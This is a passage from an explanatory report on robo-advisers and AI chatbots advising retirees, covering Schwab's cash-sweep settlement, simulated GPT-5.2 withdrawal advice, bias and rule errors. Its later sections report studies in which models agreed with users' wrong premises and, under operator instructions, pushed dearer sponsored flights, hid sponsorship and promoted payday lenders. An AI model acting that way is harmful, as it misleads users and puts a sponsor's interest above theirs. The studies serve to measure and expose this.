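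Clients who had owned only a few different stocks ended up with more stocks, less volatile portfolios and better returns. Clients who already owned more than ten gained little diversification and no better returns on average, but they traded more and so paid the brokerage more in trading fees. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes such as selling winners and holding on to losers.

*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) is the study most relevant to retirees. It covers 82,526 clients who had managed their own investments before joining a service run by the fund company Vanguard, where Utkus worked. Their average age was 63, and half were 65 or older. In this hybrid service, an algorithm designs and runs the portfolio, and a human adviser explains the plan before the client signs up.

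The share of the average client's money in index funds rose from 47% to 83%, and the share in cash fell from 22% to 1–2%. For clients over 60, the service cut the share in stocks by about 12 percentage points. If the couple with $600,000 made that change, they would have $72,000 less in stocks and would lose about $29,000 less in a 40% stock market crash, assuming bonds held their value.

Yearly fund costs fell from 0.19% to 0.09%, but most clients also paid an advisory fee of 0.30%, so their total cost roughly doubled to 0.39%. On the median portfolio of $282,450, that is an increase from about $540 a year to $1,100. In return, volatility fell by about 7%, which can be worth a lot to someone making withdrawals, while average returns barely changed. The study ran from 2015 to 2017, when markets mostly rose, so it provides little evidence of how the portfolios would have performed in a crash.

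Robo-advisers also promised to serve people whose savings were too small to interest a human adviser. In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) tested this by studying Wealthfront's 2015 cut in its account minimum from $5,000 to $500. The share of Wealthfront's clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution (about $1,000 to $42,000) rose by 16 percentage points, more than doubling. The number from the poorest fifth did not change.

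Reher and Sokolinski then used a model of lifetime saving and spending to estimate that new clients gained the equivalent of 0.8% more lifetime spending on average. The gain was 1.7% for people over 55 and 0.6% for those under 35, mainly because younger people would eventually have earned enough to meet the old minimum anyway. These gains are relative to managing one's own investments, and about 70% of the gain disappears without the better diversification. The couple with $600,000 could always have met the $5,000 minimum, so the 1.7% does not apply to them.

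None of the three studies tracked how fast people spent their savings. The 1.7% is a model's prediction, and the other results describe portfolios and trading. Many of Vanguard's clients had probably retired, but the records Rossi and Utkus describe cover age, sex and marital status, not whether someone still worked. Elsewhere, older people rarely used robo-advisers. Fisch and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of people with investments outside a pension, in which 38% of those aged 18 to 34 had used one, compared with 4% of those over 55.

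### Schwab's free service and the cash in it

Vanguard's service moved its clients almost entirely out of cash, whereas the one designed by Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokerages, depended on clients holding a good deal of it. Schwab launched Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Depending on the strategy, the software kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank, which profited by lending it.

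Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. The law firm Seward & Kissel, summarizing the SEC's order, writes that Schwab's management had set the amounts in advance to reach minimum revenue targets. Schwab's internal models showed that the cash would reduce returns by about as much as an advisory fee. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's data showed that clients would earn less under most market conditions while taking the same risk.

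In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. This included $45.9 million in profits, $5.6 million in interest and a $135 million penalty. According to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, the money would go into a fund for affected investors. The total was about four times the profits, so a firm considering the same scheme purely for profit would avoid it only if it thought the chance of such a case was above one in four.

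The SEC's case was about what Schwab had told clients between 2015 and 2018. Clients could see how much cash they held, but not that revenue targets had determined the amount. Schwab's advisory subsidiaries already owed clients a fiduciary duty, which permits properly disclosed conflicts of interest, and the settlement did not stop Schwab from keeping clients' cash at its own bank.

The cash can be expressed as a yearly fee:

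implied fee = share held in cash × (rate the bank earns − rate it pays the client)

Schwab disclosed in early 2021 that its bank was earning about 0.97% a year on the cash after paying clients, according to InvestmentNews' *How much does Schwab's cash sweep really cost clients?* (2021). The next table applies that figure to the target portfolios in Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios historical performance*, which gives results through 2023.

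| Portfolio | Stocks | Cash | Implied yearly fee | On $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-focused conservative | 0% | 29% | 0.28% | $1,690 |
| Conservative | 19% | 23% | 0.22% | $1,340 |
| Moderately conservative | 36% | 14% | 0.14% | $810 |
| Moderate | 49% | 12% | 0.12% | $700 |
| Moderate growth | 64% | 9% | 0.09% | $520 |
| Growth | 79% | 7% | 0.07% | $410 |
| Aggressive growth | 94% | 6% | 0.06% | $350 |

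A conservative investor held almost four times as much cash as the most aggressive one, and an investor who wanted cautious investments that pay an income, as many retirees do, held the most. InvestmentNews' *Schwab 'robo-adviser' bets big on cash and 'smart' beta* reported that Schwab's launch disclosure used the example of about 7% cash for an aggressive 30-year-old and 15% for a more conservative 65-year-old. Cautious people have good reasons to hold more cash, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias, but it does mean that the firm earned more from each dollar when a customer's answers led to a lower risk score.

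For most of these portfolios the implied fee is below Betterment's 0.25%, but it measures what the bank earned, and the client could lose more than that. A conservative investor with $600,000, 23% of it in cash, would lose 0.46% a year, or $2,760, if the cash replaced bonds that returned two percentage points more. For that investor, an explicit fee of 0.25% would be cheaper whenever the cash returned at least 1.1 points less than the investments it replaced.

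David Koenig, a Schwab vice president, defended the cash in *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios* (InvestmentNews, 2015). The firm expected very short-term Treasuries to return only 0.19 percentage points a year more than cash, and a fund holding them would cost about 0.15%, so clients would gain almost nothing by switching. A competitor's 0.25% fee on the whole portfolio would leave them worse off. The argument holds if such Treasuries are the only alternative, but an investor can also reach the same overall risk with less cash, more bonds and slightly fewer stocks. Schwab's own data showed that the cash usually did worse at equal risk.

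Backend Benchmarking, a research firm, estimated that clients of Schwab's robo-adviser missed $531 million of growth in the six years to June 2021, compared with paying a 0.30% fee and having their cash invested in the portfolio's bonds and similar assets. It based the estimate on one moderately aggressive account during years when markets did well. The cash helped in 2022, when stocks and bonds both fell. InvestmentNews' *Controversial cash allocations in Schwab's robo protected clients in 2022* reports that Schwab had the second-best one-year return in a comparison of robo-advisers.

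Backend Benchmarking also calculated that Schwab had earned about $185 million from the cash and would have earned $554 million from the 0.30% fee. If that is right, charging the fee openly would have left both Schwab and its clients better off, unless many clients joined only because the service was free.

Clients must still hold the cash, but they now earn more on it. Schwab's bank pays the same yield as one of the firm's government money market funds, which was 3.21% from June 2026, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*. The bank still earns income on the cash and can change how it sets the rate by giving Schwab 30 days' notice.

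### Advice that clients ignore or distrust

Removing the conflict of interest would not have been enough to help everyone. In a 2012 study by Utpal Bhattacharya and co-authors, a large German brokerage offered free, unbiased, computer-generated advice to about 8,000 customers, and only about 5% accepted. The customers who most needed the advice were the least likely to accept it, and those who accepted it hardly followed it.

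Rossi and Utkus contrast this with Vanguard's service, which makes the trades itself once a client signs up. They conclude that advice of any kind works much better when it is carried out automatically. But automation carries out conflicted advice just as effectively. Schwab's clients, for example, did not have to agree to each transfer of cash to the firm's bank.

Clients also have to stay with a service to benefit from it, and many people are uneasy about leaving their savings to software. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied this at Vanguard, which assigned each new client to a human adviser who had room, so the match was close to random. Some advisers had a better record of keeping clients than others, and the researchers measured this record for each client's adviser using only the adviser's other clients.

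Clients assigned to a human adviser with a good record were about 23% less likely to quit in ordinary markets, and the effect was larger in turbulent ones. Even experienced clients, who had already seen how the algorithm performed, were about 21% less likely to quit if they had such an adviser. Greig and colleagues infer that people dislike dealing with an algorithm as well as doubting its results.

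A retiree who abandons a plan after a 30% fall may sell at the bottom, so a reassuring phone call could be worth a great deal. But a firm collects its fee for as long as the client stays, even when leaving would be better for the client. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser might keep clients through honest explanation or through salesmanship, and a lower quitting rate is consistent with either.

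### Claiming, annuities and withdrawals

In *The Big Spenddown*, Polansky, Chandler and Mottola (2018) asked how well robo-advisers served people who had stopped saving and started spending. All three worked at FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In late 2017 and early 2018, they interviewed more than a dozen people from robo-advisers, other financial companies and investor groups. One of the firms they reviewed specialized in people in or entering retirement, while most of the others focused on general investing.

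The industry had largely agreed on how to build a portfolio for someone who was saving, but it had no accepted method for drawing one down, so two firms could give the same retiree quite different withdrawal plans. Most robo-advisers also based their advice only on the account they managed. To advise on claiming Social Security or buying an annuity, they would have needed the client's Social Security and pension income, debts, health and family medical history, and similar facts about a spouse. Collecting this information would have required a much longer questionnaire. Some human planners also lacked the tools to advise on claiming, as Polansky and colleagues point out.

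By 2020, withdrawals had become easier to automate. Charles Schwab's January 2020 announcement, *Schwab Announces Availability of Automated Income Solution Schwab Intelligent Income*, described a feature that suggests a monthly amount, selects which taxable and retirement accounts to draw from, factors in required minimum withdrawals and pays the money into the client's bank account. It shows the probability of meeting the withdrawal goal and alerts clients if a market fall puts the plan at risk. Clients can change the amount or stop at any time without penalty. Schwab does not guarantee the amount or duration of withdrawals, so the feature does not replace an annuity. The announcement does not mention annuities or when to claim Social Security.

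A tool that plans withdrawals without considering when the worker will claim Social Security could mislead the couple with $600,000. If the worker waits until 70 to claim, they withdraw $42,360 a year at first and much less once the larger checks start. If the tool assumed that they would keep withdrawing that amount and earn 2% above inflation, it would show their money running out when the worker is about 78. That warning might lead the worker to claim at 62 and give up the larger checks.

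## What language models advise, and whether it fits the person

A retiree can ask a language model about claiming benefits, annuities and withdrawals in one conversation, so the model could take the claiming date into account when it plans withdrawals. Whether it does depends on what the retiree tells it and how it uses that information. Most researchers have tested models that had no sponsor and no instructions to sell anything, so commissions did not cause the faults they found.

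### A simulated lifetime of following GPT-5.2

In July 2026, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated what would happen to people who asked a language model for advice every year and always followed it. They used GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when they ran the analysis, and worked in four steps:

1. About 1,000 US adults each wrote three messages to an AI adviser. They described their finances, asked how much to spend in the coming year and asked how to invest. The description averaged 43 words, and only 34% of people mentioned a dollar amount.
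2. The researchers created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year, every simulated person drew the messages of a random respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the simulated person's own figures in place of the respondent's.
3. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
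4. The simulation drew that year's wages, job losses and investment returns at random, updated the person's savings and returned to step 2.

Much of the advice was good. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. But nearly all the simulated people came to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Stocks averaged about 65% of their savings, and the share fell after about age 45, as economists generally recommend. Those who held individual stocks, crypto or gold held little of each. GPT-5.2 also raised useful subjects that people had left out. For example, 84% of its answers covered keeping cash available, which only 6% of respondents had mentioned.

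The simulated people followed every recommendation, whereas most customers in the German brokerage experiment turned down even free, unbiased advice.

### Spending too little in retirement

By 65, the simulated people typically had more than $1 million. GPT-5.2 then advised them to spend it slowly, and more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less. Choukhmane and colleagues compared this advice with the best spending plan calculated by an economic model, which almost never called for a rate that low.

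The benchmark needs a discount factor of 1.034 to reproduce GPT-5.2's advice. The discount factor is the weight a person puts on next year's spending relative to this year's, and it is normally a little below 1. At 1.034, spending at 90 counts 2.3 times as much as spending at 65, before allowing for the chance of dying before 90.

The advice was stricter than the usual 4% rule, which applies the percentage only in the first year. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years, so an answer of 4% meant 4% of the savings left at that point. The next table shows the effect, in today's dollars, on someone who retires at 65 with $600,000 and earns 2% a year above inflation.

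| | Withdraw 4% of what is left | New payout each year, planned to last until 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Income at 65 | $24,000 | $25,100 |
| Income at 75 | $19,500 | $25,100 |
| Income at 85 | $15,800 | $25,100 |
| Savings left at 90 | $355,000 | $165,000 |

In the first column, income falls by a third over 20 years even though nothing has gone wrong with the investments. If the savings are in a tax-deferred account, withdrawing 4% at age 85 is also less than the 6.25% that US law requires.

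Part of the gap between GPT-5.2 and the benchmark comes from the benchmark's assumptions. Its retirees all die by 90, never face a nursing home bill and don't value leaving money to their children, so they can safely spend faster than a real retiree should. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that cautious advice may help people who tend to save less than they intend. But respondents rarely mentioned inheritances, and a retiree who gets 4% as a standard answer doesn't learn whether these reasons for caution apply to them.

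Other chatbots showed the same pattern. In a study published in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), researchers asked seven, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, how fast a 67-year-old with a retired spouse should withdraw savings. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* reports that all seven recommended 4%, whatever the person's race or gender. It does not give the model versions. Four percent is a conventional starting point at 67, but the right rate depends heavily on when the person claims Social Security. The couple with $600,000 did best by withdrawing 7% for eight years while the worker's Social Security benefit grew.

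GPT-5.2 also recommended large spending cuts after a job loss. When a simulated worker's income fell by half, it recommended cutting spending by about as much, even if the worker had plenty of savings. This could be costly for someone laid off at 62, since living on savings for a few years makes it possible to delay claiming Social Security.

GPT-5.2 also did little to keep portfolios balanced. It mainly advised people where to put new savings, so the share of their portfolios in stocks rose and fell almost one for one with the market. A robo-adviser would sell some stocks after a long rise in prices, but a retiree who relies on GPT-5.2 and adds no new savings could end up with far more in stocks than planned.

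Answers to the same question also varied by chance. When the researchers submitted each message five times, the recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, or $39,000 on savings of $600,000.

### What a better prompt repaired

Choukhmane and colleagues then replaced the public's messages with their own prompt, which listed the person's exact circumstances and gave assumptions about investment returns, taxes and Social Security. They also instructed GPT-5.2 in the prompt to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning and to serve the user's best interest.

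The discount factor fell to 0.99, which is a normal value. Recommended withdrawals clustered less at 4%, retirees spent more of their savings, and workers who lost a job cut their spending less. The better prompt did not make GPT-5.2 rebalance portfolios.

Adding the missing figures did much less. In another check, the researchers appended each person's full circumstances to the ordinary messages and asked directly for numbers, and the share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only from 98.3% to 92.4%. A retiree who types in every balance may still get the standard answer unless they also ask for a plan that covers the rest of their life. An operator could put that request in its instructions so that retirees wouldn't need to know to ask.

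The pattern held in two other models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Terra. Their discount factors were 1.054 and 1.032, and both used similar withdrawal rules and let portfolios drift. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting to imitate ordinary ChatGPT use, so a user who selects a more thorough mode might get better advice.

### When risk tolerance outweighs everything else

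While Choukhmane and colleagues measured the results of following the advice, Ross and Lo (April 2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which facts about a client the advice depends on. They invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75 whose income, savings, debts, family, experience, time horizon and tolerance for risk varied almost independently. They had four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4) divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

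Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each recommendation from the client's facts. Every fact received a share of the predictive weight, s, and the shares added up to 1. The feature concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If five facts matter equally, each has a share of 0.2, and FC is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, FC is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65. FC is 1 when one fact alone determines the recommendation. For GPT-4o's stock recommendations, FC was 0.78.

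Ross and Lo summarize the weight of self-reported risk tolerance as 57% to 88% across most models. Their detailed results show a lower weight for two of the newer models:

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |

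Age and time horizon mattered much less, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 used the client's facts more evenly than the others.

A suitability test covers more than risk tolerance, which is only one of the 14 facts in the state annuity rule. Ross and Lo distinguish a client's willingness to take risk from their capacity to bear a loss. Suppose two widows of 72 both describe themselves as moderately aggressive and put 70% of their savings in stocks. One has $2 million and a pension. The other has $150,000 and withdraws $9,000 a year, or 6%, to pay her bills. If stocks fall 40% and their other investments hold their value, the second widow has $108,000 left, and her $9,000 withdrawal is now 8.3% of her savings. The first widow can probably live as before. An adviser who relied mainly on their stated risk tolerance would miss this difference.

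People also report their risk tolerance unreliably. They tend to overstate it when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and they may answer the same question differently a few months later.

Web search helped in some ways. All four models spread clients' money more widely, and the weight on risk tolerance usually fell, though it rose for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios, possibly because their searches led them to the same currently popular products. Two other AI models judged that GPT-5.4's explanations had improved, so a client could have received a less personal portfolio with a more convincing explanation. The models never searched when search was optional, only when Ross and Lo required it.

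### Whether a simple rule is good enough

Relying on risk tolerance may not be a mistake. Ross and Lo cite a 2025 study by Fieberg and colleagues that found the same pattern in a wider set of models and considered it broadly appropriate. In a standard formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969,

share in stocks = extra return expected from stocks / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

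If stocks return 5% a year more than safe investments, with a variance of 0.03, someone with a risk aversion of 3 should hold 56% in stocks, and someone with a risk aversion of 6 should hold 28%. The formula doesn't use age or income, so an adviser who followed it exactly would have a feature concentration of 1.

However, the formula applies to everything a person owns, including Social Security, which behaves much like a safe bond. Suppose two retirees each have a risk aversion of 6 and expect benefits worth $400,000 today. The one with $2 million in savings should put about 33% of those savings in stocks, and the one with $600,000 should put about 46%. A suitability review might lead to the opposite advice, since the person with less money can't afford to lose as much. Both approaches require the adviser to look at the client's finances.

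Human advisers also set a low standard for fitting advice to the client. Canadian clients' portfolios depended more on who advised them than on their own risk tolerance, whereas a model that responds to risk tolerance is at least taking some account of the client.

A simple rule may therefore be good enough for choosing a mix of funds, especially for someone who would otherwise hold only cash or a few individual stocks. It is much less useful for deciding when to claim benefits or whether to buy an annuity, because those decisions depend on health, marriage and a spouse's benefits. None of Ross and Lo's 20 products was an annuity, so their results don't show which facts the models would use in recommending one.

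Andrew Lo has been more optimistic in public. Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* quotes him as saying that GPT-5.2 is "close, if not already there" on personalization. Lo was impressed that it began with sympathy when asked about a large investment loss, whereas GPT-3.5 had answered in a neutral tone. But a model can suit its tone to a person and still recommend a portfolio that isn't tailored to them.

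### Different advice for different groups

To see whether the advice differed between groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time. The simulated people had the same wages, job losses and investment returns each time.

| Whose messages | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.9 percentage points less in stocks |
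| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions, compared with those who missed none | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.6 percentage points less in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | 4.3% less saved |

The gap between men and women could come from what they wrote or from how GPT-5.2 treated them. To separate the two, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. Women's messages labeled female led to 1.50 percentage points less in diversified stocks in a single year than men's messages labeled male. What the women wrote accounted for 0.96 points and the label for 0.54. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women wrote more about debt and safe accounts. Labels for race made almost no difference, although subtler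 clues, such as a name or dialect, still might.

Foltyn and Olsson (*The Worth of a "Wo"*, 2026) gave 33 models prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less in stock funds, and more information about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it. On a $600,000 portfolio, that is $10,800 less in stocks, which would lower returns by about $540 a year if stocks return five percentage points more than the alternative. Some retirees would be better off with fewer stocks, but an investor's gender is a poor way to identify them.

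Other tests found differences, but not all in the same direction. In the University of Georgia study, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (October 2026), an audit in India, includes a case where a man was advised to save six months of expenses and a woman three. It also found that models gave men more advice about annuities and about closing gaps in their retirement savings, while often directing women to standard savings and pension schemes.

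### Errors about pension and tax rules

Good reasoning doesn't help a retiree if the model gets the rules wrong. In 2026, the UK consumer organization Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common money questions, including some on pensions. Its experts gave Gemini 67% for accuracy, Copilot 66%, Google's AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each. These are average marks, not the percentage of answers that were correct.

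The tools did well on the value of the state pension, which is easy to look up. But ChatGPT referred someone tracing a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and two tools quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions were too few, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results when the company tested it with web search switched on. Which? did not name the model versions.

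Evidence on US Social Security rules is older and more limited. AMAC, a membership organization for older Americans, described an early ChatGPT answer that applied a rule for widows to a wife. Unlike a widow, a wife who claims early generally has to take all her benefits at once, at a reduced rate. More recently, a user complained on Google's developer forum, in *Massive miss in calculating Social Security benefits*, that a Google model had deducted money under a provision that Congress repealed in January 2025. That is a single unconfirmed report, but it describes the kind of mistake to expect when a law changes after a model's training.

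For *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, AARP called the Social Security Administration's AI phone bot about 25 times in late 2025. On some calls the bot could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, and on others it confused retirement benefits with a separate program for people with low incomes. AARP described the test as unscientific, and a legal aid lawyer said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch that April.

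A larger test, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), covered SNAP, the US food assistance program, which also has detailed rules that change often. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions correctly. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because scores had saturated, so errors of this kind may be disappearing quickly.

Giving a model the correct rules can also help. Financial Advisor reported that an early version of ChatGPT failed a quiz on retirement income, then scored 92% with access to the material a college uses to train advisers. An operator could similarly give a model official pension and tax rules, which makes factual errors easier to fix than advice that ignores a client's circumstances.

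### Few tests of claiming and annuity advice

Researchers have tested drawdown advice directly but do not appear to have published a systematic test of what language models recommend about claiming Social Security or buying an annuity. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues left out both decisions.

The available tests of chatbots' advice on when to claim Social Security are informal. In April 2026, GOBankingRates' *I Asked ChatGPT the Best Way To Claim Social Security* reported that ChatGPT's answer emphasized waiting until 70 to maximize lifetime payments for most people. A financial planner who reviewed the answer criticized it as one-size-fits-all. It suits the higher earner in the couple with $600,000, but probably not the lower earner. Another writer preferred Claude's answers in GOBankingRates' *Claude Bests ChatGPT on 3 Crucial Social Security Questions You Likely Have*. One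 conversation with each chatbot is weak evidence, because the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

The economist Laurence Kotlikoff, whose estimates of the cost of claiming early appeared above, is more critical. He argues in *Beware of AI's Social Security "Advice"* that AI systems mostly repeat what Wall Street tells people about Social Security. His company sells competing planning software, and ChatGPT's advice to GOBankingRates to wait until 70 is close to what he recommends for most workers in his own research.

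### Agreeing with the user's plan

Many people consult an adviser after they have more or less decided what to do. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the correct answer. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT, whose default model at the time was GPT-5, and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Which? reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

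*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about company filings. In one version of the test, the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed a wrong one. In another, the prompt included made-up user beliefs and preferences that pointed toward a wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Question alone | User proposes a wrong answer | User's preferences favor a wrong answer |
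|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 lost little accuracy when the user openly disagreed, but background information about the user cut its accuracy by almost half. Only 26% of its answers acknowledged that the user's preferences had influenced them. On a harder set of tasks, where models had to find the evidence themselves, the same kind of background information lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67% to 52% but left Claude Opus 4.5's almost unchanged.

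Personal finance assistants increasingly store users' preferences and plans. A chatbot might record that a user dislikes annuities or plans to claim Social Security at 62, then use that information months later to answer a different question. When Zhao and colleagues supplied the preferences through a simulated memory, most models made fewer errors on the company filings than when the preferences were in the prompt, but GPT-5.2's score still fell from 87% to 79%.

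The researchers also used a second model to remove biasing preferences before the main model saw the question. This raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49% to 67% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 55% to 71%, both still well below their original scores.

The same filter could do harm in retirement advice. A question about a company's accounts has one right answer, whatever the user wants, but a retiree's wish to leave money to her children is a good reason to buy a smaller annuity or none. A user can also express a wish and a mistaken belief in the same sentence. Suppose the 62-year-old worker writes, "I want to claim now, because I'd have to live to 90 to gain from waiting." The worker may have good reasons to want the money now, but the break-even age is a little over 80. A good adviser would correct the age and then ask whether the worker still wants to claim.

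## How owners and sponsors can steer an AI adviser, and how to prevent it

Nobody stood to gain when GPT-5.2 advised simulated retirees to withdraw only 4% a year, but the operator of a commercial product may earn more from one answer than from another. The operator can also steer advice more easily than a brokerage, which has to pay its brokers to favor a product. It can change the advice in every conversation the same day by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

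### Where money can enter

| Point of influence | How it could work | What the retiree would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals | The developer rewards answers that lead to purchases or longer chats | An ordinary answer, with the same slant in every conversation |
| Operator's instructions | Text that the user can't see tells the model to favor a partner | A confident recommendation of the partner's annuity |
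| Product menu | The operator lets the model mention only certain products | A fair comparison of three annuities, with a better fourth one missing |
| Retrieved data | A website or tool that the model consults lists paying companies first | A list of "top" annuities, with links that may earn someone a commission |
| Placed advertisements | A company buys space next to the answer | A box marked "sponsored" |
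| Referral fees | The operator earns money when the user signs up with another company | A button for getting a quote or applying |
| Keeping assets or attention | The operator earns more the longer the money or the user stays | Reasons to leave savings where they are, or agreement with the user's own plan |

Customers can normally recognize an advertisement, but other kinds of steering are harder to spot. An operator can choose a product menu that favors itself, even without an outside sponsor. In April 2019, SoFi's robo-adviser moved about 20,000 accounts into two new funds sponsored by its parent company, replacing funds from other firms. The SEC fined it $300,000, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines Robo-Advisor SoFi Wealth Over ETF Conflicts* (2021). Customers could see which funds they owned, but not that the firm had its own interest in choosing them.

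Retrieved data matters more as AI agents collect information from outside tools. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) checked 101,363 open servers that use the protocol and found evidence of ads on 579, or 0.57%. Paid content is still rare on these servers but poorly labeled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads examined carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. The ads also changed when a query showed that the user wanted to buy something.

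Most of the traceable ads came from the server's own operator, often as links that earn a commission. An agent collecting annuity quotes could return sponsored results that neither the retiree nor the agent's developer would recognize as paid. The study did not examine retirement products separately and could not count ads on servers that require a login.

Steering through training is the hardest kind to observe from outside, because it leaves no instruction or label to find. The main experiments have instead tested steering through the operator's instructions, which researchers can write themselves.

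### What models do when the operator has a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel-booking assistants. They told each model that the company had arrangements with certain airlines and encouraged it to favor them, but did not require it to. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended it more than half the time.

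In another test, the customer asked to book a flight that had no sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third test, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice from a model whose instructions promoted payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost. The table shows results for five of the newer models.

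| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on two of the tests and worst on disclosure, so a model that handles one kind of conflict well may handle another badly. The models misled customers by leaving things out, which a retiree would find harder to catch than an error. The researchers found no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stopovers.

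Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (49%). A retiree with $600,000 in linked accounts would probably seem well off, even if that money has to last 30 years.

Instructing a model to serve only the customer usually helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An operator therefore needs to test an instruction about the client's best interest in its own product before relying on it.

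*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that few were warnings.

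Maier and colleagues also found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by 75 points or more. Human brokers, by contrast, sold more of the annuities that paid higher commissions. A cap on commissions may therefore do little to change the advice of a model already instructed to favor a sponsor, but it would give the operator less reason to write that instruction.

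The exact percentages are uncertain because both teams used another language model to classify replies. When Maier and colleagues used three different models to classify the same replies from the open models, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%. Differences between conditions are more reliable than any single rate.

None of these tests involved a retirement product. Annuities are harder to compare than flights because their value depends on health, marriage and interest rates, so a sponsor's influence might be harder to notice. But models may be more careful with a $200,000 contract than with an airline ticket. Many of the models were small or old, and newer versions have replaced even the strongest ones that Wu and colleagues tested.

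In later experiments in 2026, which Pouryousef and colleagues summarize, AI agents were less likely to choose an item labeled "sponsored". The effect weakened when the agent was told in its instructions that it worked for a booking platform. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of how sponsorship affects the current leading models' advice on annuities, rollovers or claiming benefits.

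### What users can do with a prompt

Maier and colleagues tested four short requests that a customer could add to the question. All of them reduced sponsored recommendations from the open models' 46.9%:

- Asking for a neutral table of every flight, then the cheapest acceptable one: 1.0%
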